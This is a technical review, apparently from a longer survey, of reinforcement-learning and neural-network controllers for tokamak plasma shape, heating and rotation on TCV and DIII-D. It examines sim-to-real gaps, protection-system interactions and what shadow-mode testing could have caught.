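With $d=6$ kA and $K=2$, the error is 2 kA without the average and 1 kA with $K_a=3$. A true integral would reduce it to zero. A network can respond more steeply than this linear rule, and in simulation the added input reduced the bias considerably but made shape errors slightly larger. The comparison used three training runs with the input and three without. The paper reports no test of the averaged error on TCV, where the bias was seen, so the evidence for this remedy comes only from simulation.

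In shadow mode, the average has the advantage that it can't wind up as an integral does, because it never exceeds the largest error so far.

### A stricter score, in simulation and on TCV

Tracey and colleagues also tried to improve the shape by making the score stricter. The score for an error $x$ depends on two chosen values, a good one $g$ and a bad one $b$:

$$s(x)=\min\!\left(1,\ \frac{2}{1+19^{(x-g)/(b-g)}}\right)$$

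The score equals 1 at $g$ and 0.1 at $b$. The original training used $g=5$ mm and $b=5$ cm, so a boundary point 5 mm off target already had a perfect score, and bringing it closer did not raise the score. The stricter version used $g=0$ and $b=2.5$ cm, which lowered the score for a 5 mm error to 0.71. When the plasma only had to hold its shape, the average error in simulation fell from 0.57 to 0.20 cm. The paper's abstract reports this as a gain of up to 65%.

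A strict score can also prevent learning. In the snowflake task, the network has to learn to bring a second X-point roughly into place before it can learn to position it precisely. If the score is strict from the start, an X-point in the wrong place scores almost nothing, which gives the network little information about where to move it. Most networks trained this way failed to form the snowflake properly. Training with the loose score first and the strict one afterwards worked better, reducing the simulated X-point error by 57%.

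The live shape-holding tests compared three controllers. In each shot, the standard system formed the plasma, and the network took over at 0.45 seconds for one second.

| Controller | Simulated shape error | TCV shot | Shape error on TCV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier network | 0.69 cm | 70362 | 1.21 cm |
| New training software, original score | 0.35 cm | 77621 | 0.70 cm |
| New training software, strict score | 0.18 cm | 77501 | 0.86 cm |

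The new training software helped both in simulation and on TCV. The strict score halved the remaining error in simulation, but the network trained with it was 24% less accurate on TCV than the one trained with the original score. Its error on TCV was nearly five times its simulated error, compared with about twice for the other networks.

Tracey and colleagues suggest that the plasma's resistivity in shot 77501 was near the edge of the range used in training, and that the strictly trained network handled this less well. A more resistive plasma needs a stronger drive to sustain its current, so the coil currents drift further from their usual values as the shot goes on. The error started low and grew with time, as this explanation predicts. But there was only one shot per controller, and the difference of 1.6 mm is small compared with the 1 cm accuracy of the reconstruction. The results therefore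 show that the strictly trained network's simulated advantage did not appear on the machine, but not that a strict score makes a network worse.

The snowflake test was more encouraging at first. The X-point error fell from 3.66 cm in shot 70755 to 1.74 cm in the later shot 77505. That is a 52% reduction, though the paper's text gives 59.7%. In simulation the error fell much further, from 3.46 to 0.27 cm.

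In shot 77505, the network brought the two X-points from 34 cm apart to 6.7 cm apart. The plasma boundary then began to switch from one X-point to the other, the vertical oscillations grew, and the plasma disrupted 0.58 seconds after the handover. The 1.74 cm error covers only the time before the network lost control. A controller can thus have a lower tracking error than its predecessor and still lose the plasma, which is a good reason to also report whether the plasma survived.

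The abstract's claim that the TCV experiments validate the simulation results is too strong for shape accuracy. The paper's discussion is more cautious and concludes that the gap between simulator and machine now nearly outweighs any gain from further improvement in simulation.

The experiments did support a method for faster training. Simulating one second of plasma took about five hours during training, because each step took around two seconds. The team divided the basic demonstration into three pieces and used some copies of the simulator to train on each piece separately while others ran the whole shot. This cut training from about 40 hours to 10. Because coil currents reset at the start of each piece, a network could learn to drive the coils hard near the end of one without the resulting currents carrying over into the next. The team saw no sign of this in shot 77620.

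Tracey and colleagues also simulated changing a target without retraining the network. Moving the plasma's target position down by 2 cm raised the shape error only from 0.67 to 0.78 cm. A shift of 10 cm raised it to 3.4 cm, and at 20 cm the network failed to form the X-point. A successful live test is therefore evidence that the network can handle small changes to the target, but not large ones. Checking a new target in simulation takes much less computation than training, so operators have little reason to skip it.

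### A network above the classical loops

Wang and colleagues removed the network from the fast loops. Their network calculates which coil currents would hold a plasma of the desired shape:

$$I^{\text{target}}=N(s^{\text{target}},\theta)-C\,I_o$$

Here $N$ is the network, $s^{\text{target}}$ describes the desired shape, and $\theta$ contains the plasma current, the toroidal field and live estimates of the plasma's pressure and current distribution. The last term corrects for the stray field of the ohmic coils, which carry the current $I_o$. Classical loops running at 10 kHz then control the coil currents, the plasma current and the vertical position.

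The formula does not include the measured shape. The network adjusts the coil currents if the plasma's pressure changes, but if the boundary is 7 mm too far out for some other reason, nothing corrects it. The design improves on a fixed plan but is not a full shape-feedback controller, and the paper describes it in much the same way.

The network learned from about 360,000 solutions of an established physics code for the first experiments and 2.2 million for later ones. On examples kept out of training, the median error was about 18 amperes per coil, and 95% of the errors were below about 56 amperes. TCV's operators accept measurement errors of a few tens of amperes, so the approximation was good enough to try.

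Shots 86708 and 86713 tested a plasma with one X-point while neutral beams raised its pressure. The radial position, which has its own feedback loop, stayed within about 1 mm of its target. In shot 86708, the root-mean-square error over the whole boundary was about 2.5 cm while the X-point was forming, partly because the software was blending coil currents between two different types of target shape. Once the X-point had formed, the error was about 7 mm, which is below the 1 cm accuracy of the reconstruction. This remaining error appeared to be systematic, as expected without feedback on the shape.

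The team then compared the network with other controllers on plasmas with one X-point at the top and another at the bottom. They measured how closely the magnetic flux at the two X-points matched the intended balance.

| Plasma | Learned controller | Standard controller | Specialised controller | Most accurate on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | 87970 | 86710 | 86310, balance feedback at 10 kHz | learned |
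| Asymmetric | 89936 | 79102 | 79114, shape feedback at 1 kHz | specialised |

The learned controller outperformed the standard one for both plasmas. It also outperformed the specialised controller in the symmetric case, but that result is less certain. The specialised controller used a simplified estimate of the flux, which may differ slightly from the full reconstruction that Wang and colleagues used to judge the results. A version of the same reconstruction code also supplied the network's live inputs, so the comparison may favour the network a little. In the asymmetric case, the controller with direct feedback on the shape was clearly better than the learned one, and Wang and colleagues suggest adding such feedback to their design.

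### The fault in the classical layer

The unexplained radial instability in the early experiments arose outside the network. When the network changes its current targets, the software calculates in advance the voltages that the coils will need:

$$V_a=M_{aa}\dot I_a+M_{ao}\dot I_o+M_{av}\dot I_v+M_{ap}\dot I_p$$

The terms describe the voltages induced by changing currents in the shaping coils, the ohmic coils, the vessel wall and the plasma.

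The instability disappeared when Wang and colleagues left out the vessel model. Judging from the equations, a possible reason is that $\dot I_v$, the rate of change of the vessel currents, is calculated from a live estimate of those currents. This made a term meant to act in advance respond to measurements, which added a feedback path with its own delay. If the estimate was noisy or late, this path could have pushed the plasma the wrong way. The team had also successfully simulated a correction for the vessel currents' magnetic field, but left it out of the experiments because noise in the live estimates might have led to harmful adjustments.

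The fast estimate of radial position also caused trouble because it could differ from the equilibrium reconstruction by several centimetres, especially while the plasma current was changing. The team moved radial control to a slower 1 kHz loop that could use the reconstruction, but vertical position had to stay in the fast loop because of the instability. A layered design therefore needs its own commissioning work, even when all its classical parts are familiar.

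### Pulse 87970

Pulse 87970 was also meant to show that the controller could change its plan during a shot. A simple program, separate from the network, chose the targets. The program would widen the sweep of the exhaust across the wall if the plasma's pressure rose, and start an early shutdown if the ohmic coils were close to using up their range. Both functions worked in simulation.

On TCV the pressure rose less than expected, possibly because of impurities, so the sweep hardly changed. When an alarm detected that the ohmic coils were near their limit, the program selected the shutdown targets, and at first the plasma's current and elongation came down under control.

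The protection system then intervened and caused the disruption already described, because its detector reacts to a rapid fall in plasma current. Each component had worked as designed, but the detector's rule was based on the assumption that the current falls this fast only in an accident, which was no longer true with the new controller.

Wang and colleagues suggest changing the detector's thresholds or sending the protection system advance notice of planned changes. But a higher threshold delays the response to a real disruption, and advance notice lets the control software influence a system that is supposed to be independent of it. A faulty controller could signal a ramp-down and suppress a justified trip. One compromise would be to let the controller signal only ramp-downs from a list that the protection engineers have already approved.

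### Which faults a shadow run could have caught

None of these papers or talks reports a shadow stage, although TCV acquired equipment suitable for one. *Overview of the TCV digital real time plasma control system* (Galperti, Felici and colleagues, 2021) describes twin computers, labelled "release" and "debug", that can run code on the same discharge at 10 kHz while only one controls it. The laboratory intended the spare computer as a live test stand for unfinished algorithms. The DeepMind and Lausanne team may have used it that way without mentioning it, or may have gone straight from simulation to live control.

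The 19-coil network's voltage requests would have been hard to judge against the classical controller's log. Different combinations of coil voltages can produce the same plasma on TCV, so the network's requests could differ from the classical controller's on most coils and still be right. But the comparison could have exposed the uneven ohmic currents, because persistent requests for different voltages on two coils that should match would have stood out. Checking the coil currents in the simulator could have revealed the same pattern.

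The sticking power supplies are a less clear case. In shadow mode the supplies receive only the classical commands, so the network can't make one stick. The log would still record the voltage the network requested whenever a coil current passed through zero, so an engineer who knew the minimum voltage could have identified the requests that were too weak.

In shot 77501, the standard system controlled the plasma for 0.45 seconds before the handover. During that time, the PCS could in principle have estimated the resistivity without a shadow run and cancelled the handover if the value was too close to the edge of the training range. Logged data could not have revealed the oscillations that ended the snowflake shot, because they grew as the network responded to movements that its own earlier commands had helped to cause.

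Shadow mode would suit Wang and colleagues' network better, because engineers could check its output against a known answer. They could give it the plasma's actual shape as its target, then compare its output coil currents with the measured ones. Vessel currents would account for some of the difference, and several sets of coil currents can produce nearly the same shape, so the engineers would have to convert any discrepancy into millimetres of boundary movement. The test would also work on recorded shots. It might have revealed part of the systematic 7 mm error before the network controlled any coils.

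A live log would easily have shown that the two estimates of radial position disagreed. It is less likely to have shown the instability linked to the vessel model. The calculated voltages might have looked noisy, but if an unintended feedback path caused the instability, the plasma would have become unstable only once the coils received those voltages.

A shadow run of pulse 87970 would not have triggered the disruption detector, because the real plasma current would have followed the classical programme. But the log would have contained the planned ramp-down, and an engineer could have compared its rate with the detector's threshold. Running the simulated plasma current through the detector's software would have provided the same check without using a shot.

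## DIII-D shape control: longer windows and removal of the backup loop

On TCV, a network commanded every control coil from the first tests. The DIII-D team introduced its learned shape controller more gradually. In the first shot, a classical loop helped hold the plasma's vertical position, and the team removed that loop in the second shot.

The team came from the Luxembourg company Next Step Fusion, the University of California San Diego, and General Atomics, which runs DIII-D. *Advanced Magnetic Plasma Control Enabled by Reinforcement Learning*, by Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues, describes four networks that the team tested during the 2024–2025 campaign. Each network held one fixed shape, and the journal version of the team's main paper, published in *Nuclear Fusion* in January 2026, has "static" in its title. A follow-up in 2026 added moving targets and missing sensors.

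### From magnetic signals to coil voltages

On DIII-D, PID regulators normally turn errors in the reconstructed shape into commands for 18 shaping coils. The network replaces both the reconstruction and the regulators, and issues new commands every 250 µs. The separate 20 kHz vertical loop estimates the plasma's height from a weighted sum of magnetic probe signals. When this loop is on, the PCS adds its corrections to the network's commands without scaling those commands down, so the network keeps full control of the shape.

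Speed was one reason to drop the reconstruction. In a synopsis of the same conference paper, Subbotin and colleagues report that a reconstruction takes 1 to 1.5 ms and the network takes under 40 µs, less than a sixth of its control cycle.

The network's outputs go to choppers, devices that rapidly switch a supply voltage so that a coil receives a chosen fraction of it. The coil's voltage also depends on the coil's current and the state of the supply, so the team added a chopper model to its training simulator, NSFsim. The model came from GSevolve, a simulator that DIII-D already used.

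Training scored the boundary, the plasma's centre and the X-point separately and gave most weight to the worst score, so a good boundary could not make up for a badly placed X-point. Each score fell to 0.1 at an error of 8 cm. Episodes lasted at most one second and ended early if an error exceeded 16 cm.

### Convincing the DIII-D team

The company's chief executive, Aleksei Zolotarev, told the trade magazine NEI that one challenge was convincing DIII-D's staff that the software was fast and robust enough to run in the live control system. He said nobody wants a new module to "fail the whole plasma control system".

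New software can crash or run late and disrupt other algorithms in the PCS, or it can run on time without crashing but send bad commands. A bad command may end one plasma, which is a modest loss at the end of another team's shot. A crash that disables the PCS could leave the plasma with no controller.

Zolotarev doesn't say what evidence settled the matter. The short calculation time must have helped. The company also wrote its control modules in C and C++ to make them reliable and compatible with existing systems, according to ITU's *AI for Good Innovate for Impact*. Engineers can also test a controller on the DIII-D PCS against a simulated plasma, because GSevolve connects directly to the PCS. The team did this for its 2026 network, but for the earlier ones it mentions GSevolve only as a source of models and a check on the simulator.

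The team has not reported a shadow run. One would have been a good way to check for this problem, since software that crashes or runs late does so whether or not its commands reach the coils.

### Shots 201381 and 201382

In shot 201381, the proof of concept, the network controlled the shape for 0.5 seconds with the vertical loop on. Shot 201382 lengthened the window to three seconds. The operators turned the vertical loop off at 3 seconds on the discharge clock, one second after the handover, so the network must have run without it for about two seconds. Subbotin and colleagues saw no change in control quality when the loop went off, and the plasma lasted until the planned end.

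Removing the backup loop partway through the shot was a better test than starting a new shot without it. The network had already held the plasma for a second, longer than in the whole of the previous test. If the plasma had begun to oscillate just after the loop was removed at 3 seconds, the removal would fairly clearly have been the cause.

The difficulty of the test depends on the growth rate of the vertical instability, which the team did not report in its papers. At a growth rate of 300 per second, a displacement grows by 8% between commands sent at 4 kHz. At 1,000 per second, it grows by 28%, almost twice as much as in TCV's most elongated plasma, where the network sent commands more often. Live control was easier than training in this respect, because in simulation the network issued a command only every millisecond, long enough for a displacement growing at 300 per second to increase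 by 35%.

The result also depends on how much the vertical loop had been contributing. If the network already held the plasma steady, the loop's commands would have been close to zero, and switching it off would have changed little. The loop's logged commands from the preceding second would show whether this was so. The operators could also have run the classical controller in shadow mode after 3 seconds, logging the loop's commands without sending them. The loop could then have been reconnected quickly, although the papers don't describe such an arrangement.

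The three-second window was three times as long as any training episode, but nothing in the network's design depends on how long it has been running. The network has no memory, and training discounted future scores by 10% for each millisecond, so a score 10 ms ahead counted for about a third of an immediate one, and a score 100 ms ahead for almost nothing. The risk in a long window comes from slow changes in the plasma and the coils. The current inside the plasma keeps redistributing itself, and small errors in coil current can build up, so after two or three seconds the network may encounter conditions that a one-second simulation never reached. One successful shot suggests that these changes stayed manageable in that plasma.

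### More heating, weaker coil currents

In shot 201382, the beams delivered more power than in the discharge on which the team had based the training. The plasma's centre stayed on target, but its outer edge moved significantly closer to the wall. Subbotin and colleagues attribute this to higher pressure combined with the 15% drop in total coil current.

These two causes reinforce each other. A ring of plasma tends to expand outwards, somewhat like an inflated tyre, and the coils hold it in place with a vertical magnetic field. For a round plasma, the standard formula for the field required is

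$$B_v=\frac{\mu_0 I_p}{4\pi R}\left[\ln\frac{8R}{a}+\beta_p+\frac{l_i}{2}-\frac{3}{2}\right]$$

where $R$ is the radius of the ring, $a$ the radius of its cross-section, $\beta_p$ the pressure relative to that of the plasma current's own field, and $l_i$ a measure of how concentrated the current is. With $R/a=2.5$ and $l_i=1$, raising $\beta_p$ from 0.5 to 1 raises the required field by 20%. The total coil current is only a rough guide to the vertical field, since some coils mainly stretch the plasma, but a drop of 15% is hard to reconcile with a need for more field.

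Tests with a second network showed the effect of pressure more clearly. The team trained it on a plasma in L-mode, the ordinary low-confinement state, with beam power averaging 0.9 megawatts. They then tested it live on plasmas in H-mode, in which the edge holds heat much better, with 7.5 megawatts. The pressure measure $\beta_N$, which compares plasma pressure with magnetic pressure, was 0.37 in the training plasma and reached 2.4 in the tests.

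In shots with $\beta_N$ below about 0.6 to 0.7, the shape and position stayed within 2 cm of their targets. When $\beta_N$ was above 2, the errors reached 3 cm in shape and 8 cm in the position of the centre. In shot 201395, the beams switched off at 5 seconds and the plasma fell back into L-mode. The network kept control through this abrupt change, and the large deviations disappeared.

### A simpler treatment of pressure

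The team attributes this to how it simulated heating. For the first two networks, which it calls RL24, every simulated plasma started at a random temperature and then received no heat except from its own current, so it cooled throughout the episode. If the extra heat decays with a time constant of 100 ms, only 5% is left after 300 ms, and the network trains on a relatively cool plasma for most of a one-second episode.

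The controller may also have learned a response to hot plasmas that didn't suit DIII-D. In these simulations, hot plasmas were always cooling, so the right response included lowering the coil currents as the outward force faded. On DIII-D the beams kept the plasma hot, and the same response would have left the currents too low. Subbotin and colleagues don't discuss this possibility, but it would fit both the weak currents and the outward shift.

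For the next two networks, called RL25, the team stopped simulating how the plasma heats and cools. They took temperature and density profiles measured in experiments, multiplied them by a random factor of up to 4, and kept them constant throughout each episode. This made each episode less realistic, because real pressure changes during a shot, but the networks now trained on steady plasmas at high pressure as well as low.

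| Network | Training plasma | Starting states | Magnetic sensors | Pressure during an episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL24 #1 | H-mode, shot 200563 | 119 | 94 | falls |
| RL24 #2 | L-mode, shot 186093 | 1,898 | 94 | falls |
| RL25 #1 | H-mode, shot 193593 | 2,230 | 78 | constant |
| RL25 #2 | H-mode, shot 193593 | 2,230 | 69 | constant |

The RL25 networks kept the shape within 1.5 cm and the centre within 1 cm. Changes in beam power no longer visibly moved the centre, and neither did frozen fuel pellets fired into the plasma. The team also changed the training plasma, the starting states and the sensors (see the table), so we can't be certain that the new treatment of pressure caused the improvement. Still, the errors stopped growing with $\beta_N$, which was the aim of the new treatment.

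Subbotin and colleagues collected statistics from 11 shots with the same target and a plasma current of 1 megaampere:

| Quantity | Error in most cases |
|---|---|
| Boundary, averaged over its length (RL25 #2) | below 1.2 cm |
| Centre, horizontal | 0.25 cm |
| Centre, vertical | 0.5 cm |
| X-point, horizontal | 0.4 cm |
| X-point, vertical | about 4 cm |

The vertical position of the X-point was ten times less accurate than its horizontal position. Averaging over the boundary hides this because the X-point is only a small part of the boundary. However, the X-point's position affects where the exhaust strikes the wall.

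Small errors in the field of the plasma or the coils move the X-point, because it lies where the two fields cancel in the plane of the plasma's cross-section. If the combined field grows by 3 millitesla per centimetre away from the X-point, for example, an error of 12 millitesla moves it by 4 cm. The observed errors clustered around particular values instead of scattering, which Subbotin and colleagues take as a sign that the training simulator differed from the real plasma. They suspect the difference lies in the current near the plasma's edge, whose distribution they did not control in training.

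According to the paper's abstract, the controllers reached their targets "from the first discharge without additional tuning or modifications". That describes the individual networks, but the team developed the RL25 networks after live shots had exposed the weakness of RL24, so it was still using results from the machine between one network and the next, as happened on TCV.

### Why each network needs its own wiring

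On DIII-D, each network works with only one patch-panel arrangement, because the wiring determines what the network's outputs do. If someone reversed the current direction in a coil, a command meant to push the plasma away would pull it closer.

The wiring also ties the coils to each other. One end of each coil in a certain group connects to a shared conductor, the VFI bus, which has no connection to ground. Whatever current flows into the bus must flow out through other coils:

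$$\sum_k I_k=0$$

If three coils share the bus and two carry 2,000 and 1,500 amperes into it, the third must carry 3,500 amperes out, so the network can't choose that current independently. Charge stored on the bus also changes how much current the choppers can drive into it. Changing the wiring changes which coils share these limits, and the network has no separate wiring setting that an engineer could update.

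Subbotin and colleagues trained their four networks for three arrangements. Training takes less than a day, so the team can prepare for a change announced in advance, but not for one made between shots. A wrong arrangement should be easy to detect. The PCS could compare the patch panel's setting with the one stored alongside the network and block the handover if they differ.

In *Robustness by Design*, Glukhov, Subbotin and Nurgaliev propose making such conditions explicit by giving every module in a control system an "interface contract". The contract would define where the module is valid, who or what is accountable, and what takes over when it fails. For an RL24 network, it would cover the wiring, the target shape and the pressure range. The first two are easy to specify in advance, but it took live shots to find out how accuracy fell as pressure rose.

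### Moving targets and missing sensors

Sorokin, Stokolesov and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets*, replaced the fixed target shape with one that the network receives as input, described by eleven numbers. The team chose 120 varied shapes from more than 329,000 reconstructed DIII-D plasmas, all with a single X-point at the bottom, and switched the target to another shape every quarter of a second during training. Training covered about 4,000 of the 14,400 possible pairs of starting and target shapes.

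The same network was also trained to handle missing sensors. It uses 71 magnetic probes and 43 flux loops, and at the start of each training episode the program disabled each sensor with a probability of 30%. The program replaced a disabled sensor's reading with its running average and gave the network no input indicating which readings were real.

The right amount of practice with missing sensors turned out to matter. Sorokin and colleagues compared several rates in simulation, with the 33 sensors disabled that were actually unavailable on DIII-D:

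| Share of sensors disabled in training | Average shape error | Other result |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.4 cm | too little practice with missing sensors |
| 30% | 4.1 cm | X-point kept on all 120 shapes |
| 50% | 3.9 cm | X-point lost on some shapes |
| The same 33 sensors every time | 3.4 cm | useful only for this set |

They chose 30%, which makes the error 0.7 cm larger than that of a network trained for exactly the right set of sensors but lets the network tolerate the loss of other sensors, within limits. When they kept only the 58 sensors with the most influence on the network's shape estimate, the error rose to 5.7 cm. With 58 sensors chosen at random, it rose to 8.1 cm.

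On DIII-D, someone still has to identify the faulty sensors before the shot, and that list stays fixed during the shot. The live tests therefore didn't cover a sensor that fails during a discharge. Such a sensor might stick at its maximum reading, which would be much harder for the network to handle than an average value. The team lists updating the list during a shot as future work.

Another simulation moved the plasma from a shape absent from training to four extreme ones. The shape error was 2.0 cm for the initial shape and between 3.5 and 5.2 cm for the extremes. The largest X-point error, 8.2 cm, came when the target was as far out as possible. Reaching that target required large changes in coil current, and the power supplies could not provide enough voltage.

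### Live results in shots 205576 and 205580

The network then controlled two real discharges. In shot 205576 it held a fixed shape. In shot 205580 the whole plasma sat 2.5 cm further in. Partway through that shot, the X-point target moved 5 cm inwards, from 1.36 to 1.31 metres, and the X-point followed this horizontal movement closely.

Sorokin and colleagues repeated the same tasks in both simulators. In GSevolve they also ran DIII-D's classical shape controller. Each cell gives the average shape error and then the X-point error, in centimetres:

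| Task | Network, NSFsim | Network, GSevolve | Classical, GSevolve | Network, DIII-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 205576, fixed shape | 4.0 / 1.0 | 4.5 / 2.8 | 1.9 / 1.0 | 3.4 / 6.9 |
| 205580, before the move | 4.2 / 1.5 | 3.4 / 2.5 | 2.7 / 1.4 | 2.6 / 2.8 |
| 205580, after the move | 5.6 / 2.1 | 3.7 / 2.6 | 2.7 / 2.8 | 3.2 / 4.2 |

The live shape errors were smaller than those in either simulator for all three tasks. On TCV, by contrast, the live errors of the shape-holding networks had been about two to five times the simulated ones. The difference may be partly because the DIII-D network's simulated errors were already large.

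The classical controller was more accurate in five of the six comparisons in GSevolve. Engineers had tuned it for this kind of plasma, and the network's main advantage should be its tolerance of missing sensors. Sorokin and colleagues do not report how the classical controller performs with the same 33 sensors removed, so the size of that advantage is unknown. They also do not say whether the 20 kHz vertical loop was on during the two live shots, so it is unclear whether this network had as much authority as the one in shot 201382.

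### A suspected offset in the magnetic readings

The X-point error in shot 205576 was 6.9 cm, though neither simulator predicted more than 2.8 cm. Sorokin and colleagues suggest that DIII-D's raw magnetic readings may contain a systematic offset. Over the years, staff have calibrated the classical reconstruction to compensate for it, so the classical controller is unaffected. The network takes the raw signals as input and would respond to the offset as if the plasma had moved.

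Training would not have prepared the network for a lasting sensor offset. The noise in the simulated sensors changed randomly at each time step and largely averaged out, whereas a lasting offset pushes every command in the same direction. The team could train for this by drawing a random offset for each sensor at the start of an episode and keeping it until the end, much as it already does with missing sensors.

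The evidence for an offset is weak, however. Shot 205580 used the same network on the same machine, yet its X-point error before the move was only 0.3 cm larger than in GSevolve. To explain both shots, a fixed offset would have to affect one plasma position much more than another 2.5 cm away. The readings may also have drifted between the two shots.

Another possible explanation is an error in the simulated current at the plasma's edge. Subbotin and colleagues blamed this for the earlier networks' X-point error, which was also about 4 cm and almost entirely vertical. In shot 205580 the X-point tracked its horizontal target closely, so most of the remaining error was probably vertical there too. The 2026 network was trained in the same simulator and may have the same weakness. Stokolesov, of Next Step Fusion, also found the area around the X-point the hardest to reconstruct from a reduced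 set of measurements.

### Would a shadow run have shown the offset?

Shadow-mode testing probably would not have revealed an offset with the RL24 and RL25 networks. They output only chopper commands, and nobody expected these to match the classical controller's commands, so an offset would have appeared only as a small, lasting difference between the two.

The 2026 network is easier to check because it has an extra output, added to stabilise training, that estimates how far eight points on the boundary are from their targets. Adding these estimated errors to the targets gives the network's estimate of the plasma's shape, which engineers can compare with the classical reconstruction while the classical controller is controlling the plasma. An offset of the suspected kind should make the two shapes differ at the X-point in shot after shot. The comparison needs only recorded magnetic signals,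 so replaying old discharges would work nearly as well as a live shadow run and would cover many more plasmas.

Sorokin and colleagues made a comparison like this after the two live shots. The estimated points lay on average 1.4 cm from the reconstructed boundary in shot 205576 and 1.2 cm in shot 205580. These small distances are weak evidence against an offset, because the team measured from each estimated point to the *nearest* part of the boundary. An estimated X-point could be 7 cm from the real one and still score zero if it lay elsewhere on the boundary. The distance between the estimated and reconstructed X-points would be more informative. If the network placed the X-point correctly and still failed to move it, the fault would lie in its commands or in the power supplies, and a shadow run would not have revealed it.

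Good estimates in shadow mode might also get worse under live control. Stokolesov found that models trained to infer the plasma's shape from coil currents alone appeared to have learned patterns specific to the controllers that produced those currents. Different currents can produce the same shape, so such a model may fail under another controller. Sorokin and colleagues' analysis suggests that their network depends far more on magnetic sensors than on coil currents, which had about 10,000 times less influence on the shape estimate. They don't say whether they measured the currents' influence per ampere. If they did, much of the gap would come from the units, because a coil carries thousands of amperes while a probe reads a fraction of a tesla.

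Even a clear disagreement about the X-point would not identify the cause, because a network trained on a wrong edge current and a sound network given faulty sensor readings would make much the same error. Operators could tell the two apart by running known currents through the coils with no plasma in the machine. The field at each sensor, including the part due to currents in the vessel wall, is then straightforward to calculate, so a sensor offset would show up directly in the readings.

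## DIII-D heating, rotation and stability control: authority over slower actuators

The networks that controlled plasma shape on DIII-D had to keep the plasma off the wall. Other learned controllers there send commands for beam power, torque, microwave aim or gas, while classical loops hold the plasma's shape and position, so the plasma normally stays in place if one of these learned controllers sends a bad command or misses a cycle.

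The plasma's energy also changes slowly. A simple model of the stored energy $E$ is

$$\dot E=P-\frac{E}{\tau}$$

where $P$ is the heating power and $\tau$ is the energy confinement time, which Rothstein, Abbate and colleagues (2024), in *Stabilizing Tokamak Plasmas with ML-based Feedback Control*, put at 50 to 100 ms on DIII-D. With $\tau=100$ ms, a complete loss of heating for 10 ms costs the plasma about 10% of its energy. In the same 10 ms, an unchecked vertical displacement growing at 1,000 per second would carry the plasma into the wall.

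Slow actuators can still end a discharge, because heating raises the pressure and high pressure makes tearing modes more likely. In a tearing mode, magnetic field lines break and rejoin to form islands that let heat escape, and the islands can lock to the wall and cause a disruption. Rothstein, Abbate and colleagues estimate that tearing modes develop in 1 to 10 ms, whereas heating by beams or microwaves acts over about 50 ms. A controller that responds only after the mode appears will probably be too late, so most work on stability focuses on predicting the mode.

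### A choice of three beam ramps

Abbate, Conlin and colleagues built the first general framework for this kind of control on DIII-D (*A general infrastructure for data-driven control design and implementation in tokamaks*, 2023). They trained a network on about 150,000 samples from 3,500 shots to predict the plasma's profiles 200 ms ahead. A profile shows how a quantity such as temperature varies from the plasma's core to its edge.

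Every 10 ms, the network predicted the outcomes of three preset plans, in which the beam power would fall, stay constant or rise. The controller picked the plan whose predicted outcome was closest to the target, carried out its first step, and then compared the plans again. The preset plans limited how fast the power could change, because even a nonsensical prediction could only make the controller choose the wrong one of the three. A long series of wrong choices could still take the power to its maximum or minimum.

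In shot 187076, the controller took over the beams at 1.35 seconds, during the flat-top. Three beams had to stay on because some diagnostics depend on them. One of these measures the direction of the magnetic field inside the plasma, and an error in the beam set-up left it without data until 1.73 seconds. Without that data, the real-time equilibrium reconstruction produced no new pressure profile, so the controller reused the last one. By about 1.6 seconds the real pressure had dropped below its target, but the controller kept lowering the power until the data returned.

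PACMAN's later rule for missing inputs would have stopped the requests for less power, but the lower-level beam settings would then have determined the heating. A shadow run with the same beam settings would have revealed the missing data, because the diagnostic fails the same way whichever controller is in charge.

From 2.0 seconds the controller had to raise the core temperature to 3 keV (about 35 million °C). The temperature overshot slightly, then levelled off close to the target. At 2.5 seconds the target rose to 6 keV, but the beams were already at full power and an instability was growing, so the temperature stayed near 3 keV. The last phase therefore provides little evidence about the controller. Abbate and colleagues did not quantitatively compare the controller with a classical one.

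### Pressure and rotation, one at a time

A network that can set power and torque freely has more authority than one limited to three ramps. In *Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Tokamak Control*, Char, Abbate and colleagues (2023) trained such a network entirely from records of 15,534 DIII-D shots. They first fitted a model of how the plasma responds, then trained the network inside that model with reinforcement learning.

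The network's two targets were $\beta_N$, the pressure measure introduced earlier, and the difference in rotation between the $q=1$ and $q=2$ magnetic surfaces. Here $q$ is the number of times a field line circles the ring the long way for each turn the short way. A larger difference in rotation is thought to make the plasma more stable.

On DIII-D, the team tested power and torque separately:

| Shot | Beam power | Torque | Result |
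|---|---|---|---|
| 191611 | network | fixed at 2 N m | followed rising pressure targets, then overshot, oscillated and disrupted |
| 191614 | pre-programmed, up to 3.6 MW | pre-programmed, up to 2.1 N m | pressure on target, rotation difference too small |
| 191616 | fixed at 5 MW | network | poor tracking of the rotation difference |

Shot 191614 ran without feedback. The team used the learned model to search for the best constant power and torque, so the shot tested the model's predictions without the control network. This is a useful step between simulation and feedback. The paper describes this shot first, but the pressure feedback test has a lower shot number and so came earlier.

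In shot 191611, oscillations began at about 4.5 seconds. Char and colleagues later found a bug that made the beam power change by more than the network requested when beam use was high. For example, if a correction meant to remove 60% of the pressure error changes the beams by twice the requested amount, it removes 120% and the pressure overshoots every time. The bug may explain the oscillations, but the network may also have corrected too often. In training each command lasted 100 ms, but on DIII-D the network made a new request about every 10 ms, before the plasma had fully responded to the last one.

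Shadow mode would not have revealed the bug, because it logs the network's requests without sending them to the beams. A pre-programmed rise to high power could have revealed it without a network reacting to the result.

The rotation test shows a drawback of limiting authority to one actuator. The network had learned to use power and torque together to meet both targets, but in shot 191616 it controlled only torque. When Char and colleagues repeated the shot in simulation, the network again avoided large changes in torque. They suspect this is because torque also affects pressure, which was easier to control in training. If so, the network was still making compromises it had learned when it controlled both actuators. A network trained to control torque alone would have been a fairer test.

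The team ran out of time to try DIII-D's existing pressure controllers on the same plasma, but thinks those controllers would probably have been more reliable. *Avoiding m/n=2/1 neoclassical tearing modes via machine learning-based gas flow controller*, from a later project, describes a more classical way to control the same rotation difference, using a PID loop that adjusts the gas flow based on a learned estimate of the difference. The loop is meant to keep the difference above 0.8 kHz, the level below which tearing usually begins in the plasmas it is designed for. The abstract covers only offline development.

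### Raising the tolerated risk

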